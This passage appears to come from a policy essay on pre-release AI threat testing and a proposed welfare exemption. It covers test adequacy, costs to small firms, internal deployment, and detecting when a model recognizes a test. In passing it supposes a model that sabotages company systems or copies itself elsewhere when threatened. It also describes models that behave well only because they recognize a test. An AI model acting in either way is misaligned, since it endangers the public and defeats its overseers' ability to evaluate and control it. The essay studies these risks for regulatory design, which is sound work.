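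Whether the Office must accept a less harmful version of the threat test depends on whether that version is "adequate." Three hundred runs would be less harmful than 3,000, but they would not answer the Office's question, so a court should not force the Office to accept them. Stopping at the first failure is less harmful and loses nothing, so a court should insist on it. The Office would also have to defend the 0.1% standard. If it could not explain why 1% would be unsafe for this model, the developer would have a good case for the shorter test.

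Alexander and Simon also cite *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decision that set out how American courts decide what procedure is fair. A judge weighs the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. The person appointed to speak for the model is one such safeguard. Alexander and Simon propose a similar representative for an AI that can't attend its own hearing because the authorities have switched it off.

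Their case concerns a dangerous AI that is already running, whereas the threat test concerns an unreleased model, which poses little danger to the public as long as the developer keeps it secure and unused. A court could therefore find that public safety does not require the harsh test unless the developer wants to release the model. The model's interest in avoiding the test then competes mainly with the developer's profits and the benefits to users, which are weaker grounds for harming it than preventing a catastrophe.

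According to Alexander and Simon, withholding the model also does it little harm, because an AI whose data is saved experiences nothing while it is switched off and can resume later. They add that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion, so the authorities should review it regularly. A developer that withholds a model for the model's sake should likewise keep the weights and check from time to time whether anyone has developed a gentler test.

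### A total bar or a narrow exemption

Xiao and colleagues would allow no welfare exemption, either for audits or for documents about how a company built its model, because no observable outcome can show when someone has measured a model's welfare wrongly. They would also keep ethics committees focused on risks to people.

A total bar has practical advantages. It is short, it needs no Office to hear applications, and it has no wording that lawyers could stretch. The illustrative clause has seven parts, and a determined company would look for weaknesses in all of them. The phrases "credible evidence" and "as strong as" would both lead to disputes. Regulators who are short of staff may do better to spend their time on the tests themselves.

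But a total bar would not stop a company from leaving a harsh test out of its plan without giving a reason. It would also forbid changes that do the public no harm, such as dropping the repeated scenarios, if the company openly said it wanted them for the model's sake. And if models do turn out to have welfare, the bar would require developers to cause suffering that better test design could have avoided. Yoshizawa and Kanai take a middle position, recommending precautions in proportion to the evidence and the possible harm, which need not prevent anyone from shutting a model down or correcting it.

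The two approaches can be combined, because the objection to welfare pleas is strongest where they would hide information. A law could follow Xiao and colleagues on documents, inspections and audits, and allow an exemption only from a named pre-release test procedure. The illustrative clause gives no right to refuse an auditor. A developer that relied on it would have to disclose more than one that ran the test, because the Office would publish the developer's application for exemption.

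### Training the distress away

A release condition may reward a developer for training its model to hide distress. An exemption reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because applying to use a substitute test takes time and money, and retraining the model to hide distress might be cheaper.

Jhaveri and colleagues retrained Gemma in several ways. Giving the model a joyful personality lowered its frustration, but also reduced the share of planted errors it caught from about 41% to about 25%. Developers have a commercial reason to hesitate before training for cheerfulness, because it could make a model less careful.

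Their method also offers a partial check on whether retraining has merely hidden the distress. They gave the original and retrained models the same transcript of a frustrating conversation and compared what each did next. Both the internal readings and the behavior were better in the retrained model, which suggests that retraining had changed more than the tone of its answers. The Office could require developers to keep a copy of the model from before any such training and let an evaluator run this comparison. However, the method has been tried on only one model, and a developer could learn to train against the internal readings too.

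### Commercial pressure on sincere developers

Critics can fairly say that a release condition makes the model bear a burden for the public's safety. Few developers would act on their scruples about a test if refusing it cost them $102 million, as in the earlier example, and managers may persuade themselves that the test is harmless.

The exemption makes it much cheaper for a developer to spare a model from a harmful test. If the standard test costs $2 million and an equally strong but gentler one costs $5 million, sparing the model costs the developer an extra $3 million. Some developers that would never give up a launch might pay that. When no adequate substitute exists, the developer is again under pressure to run the standard test, and the exemption gives the model only a representative and a public record of the objection. A legislature that wanted to protect models as well as people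 would need a separate rule forbidding the cruelest tests. A developer with no adequate substitute for a forbidden test would then have to withhold the model, however much it stood to lose.

### Large firms and slow launches

A fixed cost is harder on a small company. A $2 million test costs 2% of the revenue from a model that earns $100 million, but 40% of the revenue from one that earns $5 million. Large developers can also afford lawyers to prepare an application. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposals, comparing audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it begins to compete with the leading companies.

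Researchers have studied this problem mainly in approval regulation, where a company can't sell a product until a regulator agrees that it is safe. A release condition is less strict because it requires a completed evaluation, not a favorable verdict. Only developers that ask for the exemption need an official's approval. The two systems still share some difficulties.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in a paper on an "FDA for AI," raise the possibility that the number of firms to regulate could be "so large as to defy manageability." *Certified Safe*, which quotes them, calls this unlikely in the near future because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. But it cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with a given level of ability will fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would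 then apply to many firms. *Certified Safe* suggests several tiers, with only reporting duties at the bottom and full review at the top. This would protect small firms but leave some capable models with little scrutiny.

*Certified Safe* also cites Carpenter and Ezell's point that AI may cause harms quite unlike those of the past. This limits any release condition, because the Office can only require answers to questions that somebody has thought of. A model could pass every required test and still be dangerous in a way nobody anticipated.

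Industry fees could ease the burden on small firms. The FDA gets more than half of its budget for the safety of medical products from fees that companies pay, and *Certified Safe* argues that an AI regulator could do something similar. But an agency may become too friendly with the companies that fund it. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund to pay independent evaluators, which would at least keep their pay from depending on their results. If companies paid into the fund according to their revenue, a startup might pay much less than $2 million for its threat test.

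Delay also matters, because people may be waiting for a model that would help them. *Certified Safe* recommends that developers submit each result as soon as they have it, so that the regulator can start checking before the last test is done. Welfare applications should work the same way, since a developer usually knows which tests the Office requires long before the model is finished and could raise its objection then. If it waits until the week before launch, it has caused much of the delay itself.

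### Untested models inside the company

Like an ordinary release condition, the illustrative clause still lets a developer use an untested model internally. A developer that refused to run the threat test would have a stronger motive to use the model internally, because that would be the only way to recover the cost of training. If the model responded to a threat by sabotaging the company's systems or copying itself elsewhere, people outside the company could be harmed too.

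*Certified Safe* lists unauthorized deployment, including internal deployment by the developer, among the main obstacles to its own scheme. The scheme would regulate models from before training until after release, with monitoring during training. A less ambitious remedy would count internal use as release once the model can access anything outside a sealed test environment. The developer could still run the model inside that environment for evaluations, including the gentler tests that the Office had approved.

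Enforcing this would be difficult because outsiders can see when a company launches a product but not what its staff use at work. The Office would need to inspect companies, and employees who report violations would need protection, which *Certified Safe* also recommends.

### Models that recognize the test

A completed test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves well for that reason. Suppose the model recognizes nine of every ten scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 runs provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, and the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1%, not the reported 0.1%. If it recognizes every scenario, the evaluator learns nothing about how it behaves when it thinks the threat is real.

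The Office could require evaluators to estimate, from the model's written reasoning and internal activity, how often it recognized the test, and to exclude those runs from the count. In this example the developer would then need 30,000 runs to reach the original standard, which would be expensive and, if the model can suffer, much crueler. Writing more convincing scenarios would be better. These may also be less brutal, because a week of constant threats from an exaggerated villain is easier to recognize as a test than an ordinary bad day at work.

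A model might also recognize a test without evaluators being able to tell. The developer would then satisfy the release condition with a worthless result, and the exemption could make this more likely if the gentler substitute is easier to recognize than the original. The developer should therefore report in its application how often the model recognizes each version. If the developer can't determine this, the Office has no good reason to treat the two versions as equally strong.
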